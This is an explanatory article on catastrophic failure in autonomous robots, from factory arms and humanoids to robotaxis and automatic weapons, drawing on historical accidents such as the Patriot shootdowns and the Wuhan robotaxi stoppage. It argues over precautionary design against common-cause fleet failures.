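# Precautionary engineering against catastrophic failure in autonomous robots

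## What would a catastrophic robot failure be, and what does precaution mean?

Precautionary engineering means designing autonomous robots, which act without direct human control, so that no malfunction can kill many people at once, even where nobody has shown that one would. Some engineers want designers to guard against such failures now, while others think this is unnecessary because current robots cannot cause them.

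Part of the disagreement comes from the word "robot", which covers both a welding arm in a cage and a driverless fuel tanker, so a claim that is plainly true of one can be wrong about the other.

### The basic terms

The usual starting point is ISO 8373, the robotics vocabulary of the International Organization for Standardization. ISO (2021) defines a robot as a programmed, powered mechanism with some degree of autonomy that moves about, handles objects or positions them. Autonomy is the ability to perform intended tasks based on the machine's current state and sensing, without human intervention. A robot must have some autonomy, so an arm that a bomb-disposal officer steers remotely, movement by movement, counts only as a "robotic device". ISO (2025) keeps both definitions in the draft of the next edition.

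An autonomous robot here means a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person directing each movement. This includes driverless taxis, since ISO lists carrying people among the tasks of service robots. It also includes guns that find, track and fire on targets by themselves.

Everyday speech runs together three words that safety engineers keep apart. In ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, ISO (2010) defines harm as physical injury or damage to health, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of how probable the harm is and how severe. A heavy arm swinging through a space where someone may stand is a hazard all day long, including on days when it works perfectly. The risk may still be small, if a fence keeps people out, and engineers call whatever remains after such measures the residual risk. The standard also has designers assume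 that a hazard without protection will lead to harm sooner or later. (ISO has a replacement for the 2010 text in draft.)

Engineers of automated vehicles sometimes use "hazard" differently. SAE International, the vehicle engineers' association, uses it for a state of the whole system that leads to a loss under the worst outside conditions. A car that follows another too closely is in such a state before anything has gone wrong. The ISO sense is more useful for robots because it counts the moving arm itself as a hazard.

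ISO defines a malfunction as the failure of a machine to perform an intended function, and a note to its definition of "failure" excludes items that consist only of software. This suits a snapped cable better than a modern robot, whose software can run exactly as written and still drive the machine into someone. In the dispute about robots, "malfunction" has to cover any harmful behaviour that the makers and operators did not intend, whether it starts with a broken part, a mistake in the software or an intruder. Machines that choose to attack people are a separate subject.

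When a robot can no longer operate safely, it should enter a safe state. For a factory arm, that usually means standing still. For road vehicles, the safe state is called a "minimal risk condition". BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a collision or other loss when a trip cannot continue. Where and how to stop depends on the setting. Connected Automated Driving's glossary entry *minimal risk condition* gives two examples. A motorway car with a minor sensor fault may pull onto the hard shoulder and switch on its hazard lights, while a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might stop at once. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) calls the term ambiguous and reads it as covering both where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. Some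 machines have no obvious safe state. For example, a two-legged robot that cuts its own power falls over and could injure someone nearby.

Aviation has the clearest model for defining catastrophic failure, the term at the centre of the dispute. *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, part of the US rules for large airplanes, defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would result in multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. The rules require that such a condition be extremely improbable and that no single failure can cause it. In its guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA, the US aviation regulator, also asks manufacturers to consider people outside the airplane, such as ground crew, which is relevant to robots because the only people they put at risk are often outside the machine.

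In robotics, a catastrophic failure (or mass-casualty failure) is a malfunction that kills or gravely injures many people in one event. "Many" has no agreed threshold, and "one event" is harder to define. If a faulty update makes a hundred cars each hit one person within the same hour, the collisions are one event because they have the same cause and nobody has time to intervene between them. A hundred unrelated collisions over a year are a grave problem with the same toll, but society has time to notice them, investigate and correct the design along the way.

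### Four causes

The simplest malfunction starts when a part fails. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) gives the example of a brake actuator that overheats, so the robot cannot stop in time. Engineers can trace such failures from cause to effect and can usually reproduce them, and testing before deployment catches many of them.

In other cases every part works and the software meets its specification, but the specification is wrong. The same paper describes a humanoid kindergarten helper that is told to put a can on a table. The robot can follow that instruction by setting the can down two centimetres from the edge, where it falls on a child when another child bumps the table. The paper's remedy is to require a distance of at least ten centimetres from the edge. A spare motor or a second computer would not have helped, because the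 robot would still have followed the same instruction. Odinokov and Yavorskiy also mention a specification failure in groups, where warehouse robots each behave correctly but block one another.

A third kind of malfunction occurs in learned controllers, which get their behaviour from training data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Suppose a vehicle's vision system has learned from thousands of hours of people walking and standing, and then comes upon someone lying in the road. The system has a poor basis for its output, even though nothing is broken and the specification may contain no identifiable mistake. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robots with learned controllers, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) class such hazards under behavioural safety, which they describe as the newest and least codified part of the field.

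Finally, an attacker can take control. *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a test, shared at the IROS 2026 robotics conference, in which a hacked humanoid stabbed a stand-in for a human hand. The test involved one robot and one artificial hand, which is far from mass casualties, but it shows how an intruder could use an ordinary robot's strength to injure a chosen target. Feng and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A program without proper credentials joins the robot's internal message network and sends a false speed command that drives the motor past its safe limits, bypassing even careful planning software.

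Engineers have traditionally treated accidents as a "safety" problem and attacks as a "security" problem, with different specialists for each. Feng and colleagues argue that the two converge in robots. A stray reflection and a hostile laser pulse can produce the same false obstacle in a car's laser sensor, and the car brakes just as hard for either. Unlike a stray reflection, though, an attack can be timed for when the street is crowded.

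### How many people one failure can hurt

Most malfunctions hurt nobody. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes a day. Nearly all of these might be dropped parts and missed grasps. Whether a mistake can become a catastrophe depends on the energy or dangerous material the robot controls, how many people are within its reach, and how many robots fail together.

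A rough formula ties these together. If *m* machines fail together, *n* people are within reach of each, and each of those people has a probability *p* of death or grave injury, the expected number of casualties is

*m* × *n* × *p*

Energy and dangerous materials mostly add to the harm by raising *p*. Suppose a thousand household robots each have three people nearby, and each person has a one-in-a-hundred chance of grave harm. The expected number of casualties is 30. For a single vehicle with a toxic cargo, 500 people nearby and a one-in-ten chance of grave harm to each, it is 50. The formula is only a guide, partly because its terms depend on each other. A gas cloud, for example, raises *p* and also spreads the danger to people who were far from the vehicle.

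*m* is the easiest term to misjudge. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several items fail because of a single event, rather than because one failure set off the next. Robots from one maker or operator often form a fleet, meaning that they share software, updates or remote services. A wrong specification or a gap in training is therefore present in every robot in the fleet, whereas a worn brake usually affects only one. Yet a shared flaw does not by itself make machines fail at the same moment. Cars that misjudge a person lying in the road do so only when they encounter one, which happens to different cars on different days. A mass failure also needs a shared trigger, such as a new update, a server outage, a date that the software mishandles or an attacker's signal. Feng and colleagues describe how tampered training data or a compromised update channel could plant behaviour that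 stays dormant until a particular scene triggers it.

A factory arm scores low on nearly every count. It can be heavy and fast enough to kill, but it is bolted down and can reach only what the ISO draft calls the maximum space, the volume that its moving parts, tool and workpiece can sweep through. Usually only a worker or two could be inside it. Around 5 million industrial robots are in use, according to Rachman and colleagues, but even if every arm in a plant malfunctioned at once, people outside those volumes would mostly be safe. The exception is an arm that handles something dangerous, such as explosives or molten metal.

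The home humanoid has less energy at its disposal and only a household within reach, though holding a knife or a pan of boiling oil changes *p* a good deal. One machine could kill a family, most plausibly by starting a fire. Anything larger would require failures in many homes at once. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that humanoid shipments will rise from roughly 2,500 in 2024 to about 82,000 in 2026. Fleets large enough to matter are therefore becoming possible, even if those machines come from many makers and a good share of them never enter a home. Research has not explored this route very far. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrate on physical safety, such as collisions and falls, while fewer address cybersecurity. Collisions and falls are more likely, but they usually harm only one or two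 people.

All three factors become serious with a driverless taxi. A car at speed carries far more energy than an arm or a humanoid, and its reach is anywhere it can drive, including a crowded crossing or a bus queue. The operator's cars may also depend on the same maps, models and update service. A shared fault that disabled braking could kill people. A fault that sent every car to its safe state could block the streets and frustrate other road users, and people could die if ambulances were stuck behind the cars.

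A single tanker truck carrying petrol, chlorine or liquefied gas could cause a catastrophe, because a crash in a tunnel or town centre could harm hundreds of people who were not in the truck's path. This hazard also exists with human drivers, but automation changes which faults can lead to a crash and whether other trucks share them.

Unlike the other machines, the automatic gun is designed to use lethal force, so it can kill someone by mistake just by firing at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction. A single gun can cause a catastrophe if it has enough ammunition and people are in range. Ceasing fire is not always safe either, because it may leave the people the gun was protecting exposed.

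So a single tanker or gun can cause a mass-casualty failure. For the humanoid, and to some extent the taxi, the argument depends heavily on whether many machines can fail together dangerously, which is much harder to settle.

### Prevention and precaution

Prevention means acting on a known risk. A fence around a factory robot arm is prevention, because past accidents give some idea of how often moving arms injure people, and the remaining question is how much protection is enough. Precaution means acting on a danger that would be serious if it were real, before anyone has shown that it is likely or even possible in practice. A rule against updating every household robot of one make within the same hour would be precaution, because nobody has yet seen an update make thousands of them dangerous at once. After the first such accident, the same rule would be prevention. The distinction depends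 on the state of the evidence, so the same measure can be prevention for one machine and precaution for another.

ISO warns designers not to presume that a machine's risk is low because it has had no accidents, few accidents or only mild ones. A clean record is weak evidence of safety for machines that have existed in numbers for only a year or two, but it is not evidence of high risk either. Versions of the precautionary principle, the family of rules that call for protective action before there is proof of harm, differ over how strong the suspicion of harm must be and how much the protection may cost.

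## What have robot malfunctions done so far?

Robots have usually killed people one at a time, and many of the dead were workers who had gone within reach of a machine to repair or clean it. Robotic weapons have sometimes killed several people at once. Driverless taxis have failed by the dozen in two cities, though so far these failures have mostly blocked traffic.

### Deaths at work

Robert Williams was 25 and worked at a Ford plant in Michigan, where an automated storage system fetched parts from tall racks. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level, and a one-ton transfer vehicle struck him from behind and crushed him. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) reports that half an hour passed before anyone found his body. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th* lists his death as the first caused by a robot.

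Accounts differ on why Williams was up there and what had gone wrong. Posch writes that the inventory system had a problem and that Williams had to fetch parts by hand. The Michigan Court of Appeals wrote in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* that he went in to investigate a malfunction in the storage system. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1989), Justice Levin described the machine that hit him as itself malfunctioning. A malfunction killed him if the vehicle moved when it should have stood still, but if it was making a normal trip, he died because he was in the same space as a running machine.

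A jury awarded $10 million against Litton, which had designed and built the system, and Litton settled for less. Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford, arguing that Ford had promised to train its workers and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out, which stops a machine from starting while someone is inside, was on. The court rejected the claim because Ford had never expressly agreed to pay for such losses, so it did not decide whether Ford had broken its promise.

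Record-keeping in those years was patchy. Six years after Williams died, the US public health agency, CDC (1985), described a later death as the first documented case in the country. The victim, a die-casting machine operator, had crossed a safety rail, and the back of the robot pinned him against a fixed pole. Posch adds that the man had taken a one-week robotics course three weeks earlier. In Japan in 1981, maintenance worker Kenji Urada climbed over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if opened. He accidentally switched the arm on, and it crushed him while colleagues who did not know the controls looked on.

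Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, found 41 deaths over 26 years, or about 1.6 a year, compared with roughly 5,000 American deaths at work each year from all causes. The government's census of fatal work injuries had no separate code for robots, so Layne searched its short written descriptions for terms such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to check that a robot had played a part.

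Thirty-four of the robots were stationary. Thirty-two descriptions mentioned direct contact with a robot moving under its own power. Maintenance came up in 24 of the 41 deaths, and 17 of those descriptions named the task, which in 12 cases was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. So most commonly, a small problem stops production, someone goes in to deal with it without cutting the power, and the robot starts moving again. In one case Layne cites, a worker was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them.

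Many of these robots may have been following their programs correctly when they killed someone, even though the jam or dirty sensor was a malfunction. The 41 deaths are therefore a poor measure of how often robots malfunction dangerously, though they are a good guide to how people get hurt around robots.

Layne believes the true number is higher, because he did not search for words such as "manipulator" and some descriptions had too little detail to confirm that a robot was involved. Only 53% of the confirmed cases in the first half of the period named the type of robot, compared with 91% in the second half. EHS Today, a workplace safety magazine, reports that researchers at the same institute had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, about 50% more than Layne found, in a shorter period. The two counts may be based on different definitions of a robot, since Layne stresses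 that no clear definition exists. A census of deaths at work also excludes bystanders such as Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car struck and killed in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona.

Even so, the trend is fairly reassuring. Layne found 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual worldwide installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000. The comparison is rough because it sets American deaths against worldwide installations. But descriptions with too little detail would have hidden more deaths in the early years than later, so deaths may actually have risen less than these counts suggest, or even fallen.

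Injuries are much more common than deaths. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* reports 369 accidents that injured operators in South Korea between 2009 and 2019, 355 of them in manufacturing.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, give some idea of how faults combine. They were designing a system to work out who is responsible when a group of robots causes harm, and they wanted their test cases to resemble real accidents. So they compiled 42 public records, including investigation reports and accident narratives from US workplace safety agencies. They sorted these by pattern:

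| Pattern | Entries |
|---|---|
| A single wrong command | 11 |
| A missing safeguard, such as a lock-out that nobody applied | 11 |
| An unexpected start during maintenance | 7 |
| A command that never took effect, or a defeated protection | 6 |
| A mixture of several faults | 6 |
| A bad instruction passed down a chain | 1 |

Du and Chen found that whenever an accident involved several faults, all of them were necessary, so one more working safeguard would have prevented the harm. For example, a worker who has locked out the power will survive a stray start signal.

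The evidence is thin, however. The entries are not a random sample, and they include Layne's study and published lists of accident types as well as individual accidents. They also come mainly from industrial workplaces, so we can learn little from them about fleets, where a hundred machines can have the same fault.

### The gun at Lohatla

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and injured 15 more during a live-fire exercise at Lohatla, in the Northern Cape. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, described the accident to parliament four days later, as reported in the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007). Eight guns stood in a line, 20 metres apart, firing at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the right-hand end stopped working, and technicians repaired it while the others kept firing,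 which Lekota called normal drill. When the repaired gun fired again, it swung all the way to the left, pointing along the line of guns, and one barrel let off 15 to 20 explosive shells.

Lekota said the burst lasted an eighth of a second, but that cannot be right. Guns of this type fire about 550 rounds a minute from each barrel, so 15 to 20 shells would take around two seconds. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) does give two seconds, but for only eight shells. The day after the accident, *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) had reported that the gun swung wildly and sprayed hundreds of shells until both its magazines were empty. It also described an officer who risked her life trying to stop the gun. If the later accounts are right, she would have had almost no time to do so.

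A military board of inquiry blamed a mechanical failure, according to Semono (2008) in *Lekota*. The board found that a connection had broken between the gearbox that turns the gun and the lever that selects hand or motor drive. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country, and Lekota said the manufacturer had not told South Africa about it. According to Engelbrecht, the military and the police ruled out negligence and software as causes.

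Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defences in the 1990s, was not convinced. Soon after the accident he told ITWeb, a South African technology news site, that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to hold it, and the gun knocked the poles down. He had also heard that its maker, Oerlikon, had warned against fully automatic control. When the board published its conclusion, he told Engelbrecht that the gun seemed to have lacked end-stops, which physically prevent a barrel from turning outside a set arc.

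Young had no direct evidence that software caused this accident, and ten guns with sheared pins make the board's explanation quite plausible. His point about end-stops is stronger, because a solid block could have stopped the barrel whether the fault was in a pin or in a program. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, asked a similar question in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*: what had happened to the fixed safety pins that should also have limited the gun's field of fire? By then, a new defence minister had confirmed that the report was complete but had not released it.

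Lekota said that all eight guns at Lohatla were in manual mode, with their barrels clamped in position, and that a computer enforced the firing boundaries only in electric mode. If so, no computer was aiming the guns, though people sometimes cite the accident as a case of a robot killing soldiers. It is still relevant to autonomous weapons because one broken part was enough to kill nine people before anyone could react.

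### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot air defence system is much closer to an autonomous robot. In its automatic mode it detects a target, classifies it and fires unless an operator intervenes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied the shootdowns at the Army's request and explains each one in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In the first, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the crew were allowed to fire on such missiles in self-defence.

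Commanders then ordered units to keep their launchers on standby, so that someone could check again before the system fired. This precaution failed the next time it was needed, when electromagnetic interference made the radar show a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the battalion's units were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. When the interceptor neared the place where the missile should have been, it switched on its own seeker and found the F/A-18.

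The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found several weaknesses that had contributed. The equipment for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones worked very poorly, as many training exercises had already shown. Patriot batteries had weak links to other air defence units and could be left to operate almost alone. Operators had learned to trust a largely automatic system. The panel cautioned that it often had too little data to establish exact causes.

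US Central Command gave a simpler explanation for the first case, a faulty transponder on the Tornado, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. That could explain why Patriot did not identify the aircraft as friendly, but not why it classified the aircraft as a missile. People also made identification mistakes. In a third incident, a US pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

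Patriot's error rate was far higher per engagement than per coalition flight. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down roughly one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 of them. But US Patriot units engaged only 11 targets, nine enemy missiles and two friendly aircraft, so almost one in five targets was friendly. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, a very small chance of misidentifying each aircraft can still produce a large share of wrong shots.

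Hawley puts much of the blame on the Army, which trusted the automation too readily and trained its crews too little. He warned about this in an unpublished 1992 paper. In his view, a poorly trained crew makes an automated weapon "a de facto fully automated system", even with people at the controls. Neither shootdown killed many people, because the aircraft carried few, but the same mistake could kill hundreds if the system hit an airliner.

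### Two airliners and a train

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed far more people than any of these accidents. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

In both cases a function called MCAS pushed the nose down when it should not have. Boeing had added MCAS to make the airplane handle more like earlier 737s. It moved the horizontal tail whenever a sensor showed the nose at too steep an angle to the oncoming air. The airplane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On each flight that sensor gave a false reading, and the software, working as designed, repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots struggled to raise it. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counteract it within seconds. The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and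 is limited in how often and how strongly it can act.

It is debatable whether this counts as a robot malfunction. MCAS sensed its surroundings and moved a large control surface without a person directing it, and the Lion Air pilots' manuals did not describe it. But it had one narrow job on an airplane that two people were flying. Their attempts to overcome it were part of both accidents, whereas a driverless truck has nobody on board to try. It makes sense to leave the 346 deaths out of the toll from robots but still learn from the design error. The sensor faults were ordinary, and they led to catastrophe because the specification gave one sensor so much influence.

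The crashes came more than four months apart because it took a bad sensor on each airplane to trigger the same flaw. Regulators warned pilots after the first crash, but airlines kept flying the model until after the second.

The Washington Metro collision of June 2009 was a similar case on the ground. Track equipment failed to detect a stationary train, so the automatic control system let the next train run into it. The operator braked too late, and nine people died. Most people would not call the train a robot, because it ran on a fixed track and, like the 737 MAX, had a person at the controls. If it does count as one, the collision was a mass-casualty failure by a civilian ground robot.

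### When the taxis stopped

Driverless taxis have provided the clearest examples of many robots failing at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped in the streets. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

Within days, Waymo explained that its cars are programmed to treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they did so at more than 7,000 junctions that day. But sometimes a car sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars stood waiting in traffic that was already bad. The fleet could get stuck without the cars breaking down because a procedure that was sensible for one dead light did not work for a whole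 district of them. Waymo said it would give the cars more information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively.

The stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more serious, and the public knows less about it. That evening, cars from Apollo Go, the Chinese technology company Baidu's taxi service, began stopping on main roads and stayed there. The AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on Baidu puts the number at 100 or more, some of them on elevated roads. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), gives 80 to 100 and reports that several drivers could not avoid the stopped cars and hit them from behind.

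City police said that the passengers got out safely and nobody was hurt. In a notice quoted in FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), they gave a system failure as the preliminary cause. Several collisions can happen without injury, especially in slow traffic, but the outcome in Wuhan was probably somewhat lucky. A stopped car on an elevated road endangers whoever is behind it, and a passenger who gets out may step into moving traffic.

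Passengers' experiences varied widely. One told reporters that the screen asked him to stay seated with his belt on and said staff would arrive in about five minutes. After ten minutes he pressed the emergency button and reached someone within seconds, who told him he could leave. The door opened normally. Another passenger pressed the button several times and was cut off each time, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). He then had to call customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered. The Phoenix commentary mentions someone stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police came. A help line designed for occasional breakdowns could easily fail in this way when a whole fleet stops at once, though Baidu has not confirmed that this was the cause.

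The leading theory is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. The commentary states as fact that this happened and triggered the cars' minimal risk response, which was to stop where they were. The theory fits a customer service worker's statement to the first passenger that there was a network fault. An industry insider quoted by FintecDaily also thought a safety check had probably stopped the cars, and compared the event to the one in San Francisco. If they are right, each car did roughly what its designers intended for a car in trouble, but stopping in place was a poor choice for a hundred cars on the city's ring roads.

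None of this is an official finding. Two days after the stoppage, a Wuhan transport official promised that the authorities would publish their investigation's results. FintecDaily reported in September that Baidu had still not disclosed what caused the failure or what it had changed. A draft of China's mandatory safety standard for automated driving, completed in June, requires cars to use their own systems to handle a lost connection. This requirement fits the cloud theory, but it would make sense whatever happened in Wuhan.

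By early August people could hail the cars again in three outer districts, though some users in one of them, Caidian, waited a long time without getting a car. Chinese authorities had also frozen robotaxi permits. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis après les incidents* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that the freeze ended in July.

In the formula *m* × *n* × *p*, the Wuhan stoppage had a large *m* but a small *p*, because the cars simply stopped. A fault that made the same cars accelerate or ignore red lights would have been far more dangerous. Both stoppages show that a fleet can fail together in ordinary use, without an attacker, but they are not evidence that such a dangerous fault is likely.

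### How much the record can show

Excluding crewed trains, this record contains no mass-casualty event caused by a civilian ground robot. This is strong evidence that factory arms rarely, if ever, cause such events, because companies have used them for more than half a century and even an incomplete record would probably include an arm that killed ten people at once.

The absence of a catastrophe so far is much weaker evidence of safety for connected fleets. Baidu launched Apollo Go in August 2021. By mid-2026 its cars had driven more than 350 million kilometres, over 240 million of them fully driverless, and the service had reached 28 cities. That much driving would have revealed a common failure that kills one or two people. Evidence about rare failures of a whole fleet depends instead on how many years large fleets have been running and how many updates and outages they have been through.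 If fleets like this caused one catastrophe every 20 years on average, there would still be about a 78% chance of getting through any five years without one.

Secrecy makes the record less useful. The Defense Science Board published a summary of its Patriot report but kept the rest classified. Engineers at other taxi companies cannot check their cars for the fault that stopped Baidu's until someone discloses what it was.

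## Why do some engineers want robots designed against mass-casualty failure now?

Supporters of precaution expect a mass-casualty failure to come from something many robots share, which may show no sign of trouble until it fails. They are therefore not reassured that robots have mostly killed one person at a time. They also argue that complex systems have accidents nobody foresaw, that an attacker can use one weakness against a whole fleet, and that protection is cheap to design in now but will be expensive to add once millions of robots are in use. These arguments are more convincing for some robots than for others.

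### Identical machines fail together

Suppose a city has 500 driverless taxis, and each breaks down at random on one day in 1,000. A taxi will break down somewhere in the city about every two days. Five or more will break down on the same day about once in 16 years. The chance that 100 will break down on any given day is less than 1 in 10¹⁹².

Suppose instead that the taxis never break down by themselves but all depend on one server, which fails on one day in 1,000. All 500 will then stop together about once every three years. Each taxi still stops on one day in 1,000, so anyone who looked only at how often each taxi stops would think the two fleets equally reliable.

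Real fleets have both kinds of failure. If the server caused one in every hundred of a taxi's breakdowns, the whole fleet would stop about once in 270 years. If the world had 50 such fleets, one of them would stop every five or six years.

Machines can also fail together without a shared server, if they have the same flaw and meet the same trigger. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, gives the example of eight F-22 fighters on their first deployment to the Pacific. As they crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Testing had not revealed what the software would do at the date line, even though its location was well known. Scharre notes that thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, because people differ more than copies of a program do.

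Few studies have measured how robot fleets fail. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (Yu et al., 2026) followed 96 two-armed robots that spent a day learning to pack phones into boxes. In just under seven hours of operation, 22 of the robots had a total of 30 faults. Nineteen faults began with a computing or network problem, nine with hardware such as joints, batteries or sensors, and two with a robot that was not ready, for example because it was switched off.

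Some of these faults came in clusters. When a computer ran out of memory, four robots stopped within two minutes of each other. The paper's figures imply that 11 of the 30 faults began within two minutes of the previous one, compared with about four if all the faults had been independent.

Even so, the fleet completed 99% as many tasks in the ten minutes after a typical fault as in the ten minutes before, and it lost only 1.3% of its working time to faults. But all 96 robots got their movements from six cloud servers over a single link, and losing that link would have stopped them all. Yu and colleagues report no such failure and leave it out of their model of lost time. One day without such a failure is little evidence of how likely it is, because it might happen only once in three years.

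The robots also pooled their experience to train a common controller, which raised the success rate in phone packing from 79.2% to 98.3%. But when only eight robots supplied the experience, the new controller did worse than the old one on two of the five tasks. A shared update can therefore make a whole fleet perform worse without any tampering.

In this experiment, a worse controller packed phones badly. A shared fault can kill many people only if it makes machines do something dangerous, and so far fleets have mostly just stopped, as in Wuhan. The argument is strongest for driverless vehicles and automatic weapons, which can kill bystanders if they malfunction. It will apply to home humanoids if one make becomes common. It hardly applies to factory arms, because few people are within their reach.

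### Accidents nobody foresaw

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the classic version of this argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984). He focused on systems whose parts affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot easily see. In these systems, one failure also leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which engineers call tight coupling. Perrow thought that small failures in such systems would eventually combine into a disaster, however careful the staff were.

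Scharre retells Perrow's main example, the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two pumps that cooled the reactor. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left closed a valve they needed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have revealed this. As the pressure rose, a relief valve opened and stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the stuck one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost $1 billion.

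Each of these faults was ordinary and preventable, but nobody had planned for the combination. Two of the faulty valves were part of the safety equipment, so adding more safety devices does not always make a system safer.

Robot fleets can have similar combinations. In the phone-packing experiment, cloud servers computed each robot's next movements from its latest camera images, and a robot's control program restarted if it crashed. Each feature is sensible on its own, but if a program crashed and restarted while a reply was on its way, it could receive movements meant for an earlier position, with no error message. Yu and colleagues foresaw this and made restarted programs discard old replies.

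Engineers are unlikely to notice every software error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at the lowest rate, a program of 20 million lines, about the size of the F-35 fighter's, would contain 2,000 errors. Most would probably be harmless, but nobody could test every combination of circumstances to find the harmful ones.

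Scharre applies Perrow's argument to autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person approving each one. He asks how much damage a faulty weapon could do before someone stopped it, and compares three ways of attacking enemy radars:

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen.
- The Harpy, a flying bomb, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours before it dives into a radar.
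- A hypothetical autonomous drone could carry several missiles and search for 8 to 24 hours.

Suppose the HARM, the Harpy and the drone all mistake civilian radars for enemy ones. The number of people this flaw could kill differs greatly among the three. The HARM will hit a civilian radar only if one happens to be in its narrow field of view. The Harpy can search for hours but can hit only one. The drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles, and every other drone with the same software could be doing the same.

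A person who can intervene between attacks limits the damage, even if they miss the first mistake. Patriot crews did not prevent either of the 2003 shootdowns, but Scharre points out that they regained control afterwards. He thinks a Patriot system that nobody could halt might have shot down far more friendly aircraft. But a person needs time to intervene, and the soldiers at Lohatla did not have it.

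The weak point in Perrow's argument is that "sooner or later" could mean a very long time. Even an accident that happens once in 100,000 years is inevitable. Scharre accepts that designers often cannot predict the rate, and he notes that nuclear power and space travel have become safer since the 1970s. So the argument does not show that a robot catastrophe is likely soon, but it does give designers a good reason to limit the harm from any failure, including those they have not thought of. Limiting harm matters most for autonomous weapons and for vehicles in fast, dense traffic, whereas a slow warehouse robot usually leaves people time to switch it off.

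Feldman, Dant and Lutters (2018), in *Disrupting the Coming Robot Stampedes*, imagine an unforeseen accident in a fleet of identical driverless cars. As a wildfire moves towards Los Angeles, police close a motorway full of them. The routing software finds a detour, but it runs through neighbourhoods where the satellite map does not yet show the fire. Nobody has trained the cars to recognise sheets of flame, so thousands of them drive up a narrow ridge road into the fire. Three or four leave the road every second until the wrecks form an obstruction that the software can recognise.

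Feldman and colleagues then retell the story with several makes of car. One unreliable model breaks down on the ridge and blocks the road early, so the other cars turn back and hundreds of people survive. The paper proposes rules, similar to competition law, that would require a minimum number of independent systems in large applications such as transport.

The scenario is fiction, and the research behind it simulated how opinions spread through groups rather than how traffic moves. Several safeguards would also have to fail for it to happen. At the stated rate, 1,000 cars would leave the road in about five minutes, so an operator who noticed cars vanishing could save many people, but only by acting very quickly. Still, it is believable that every car could follow its instructions correctly and drive into danger because they all relied on the same outdated map.

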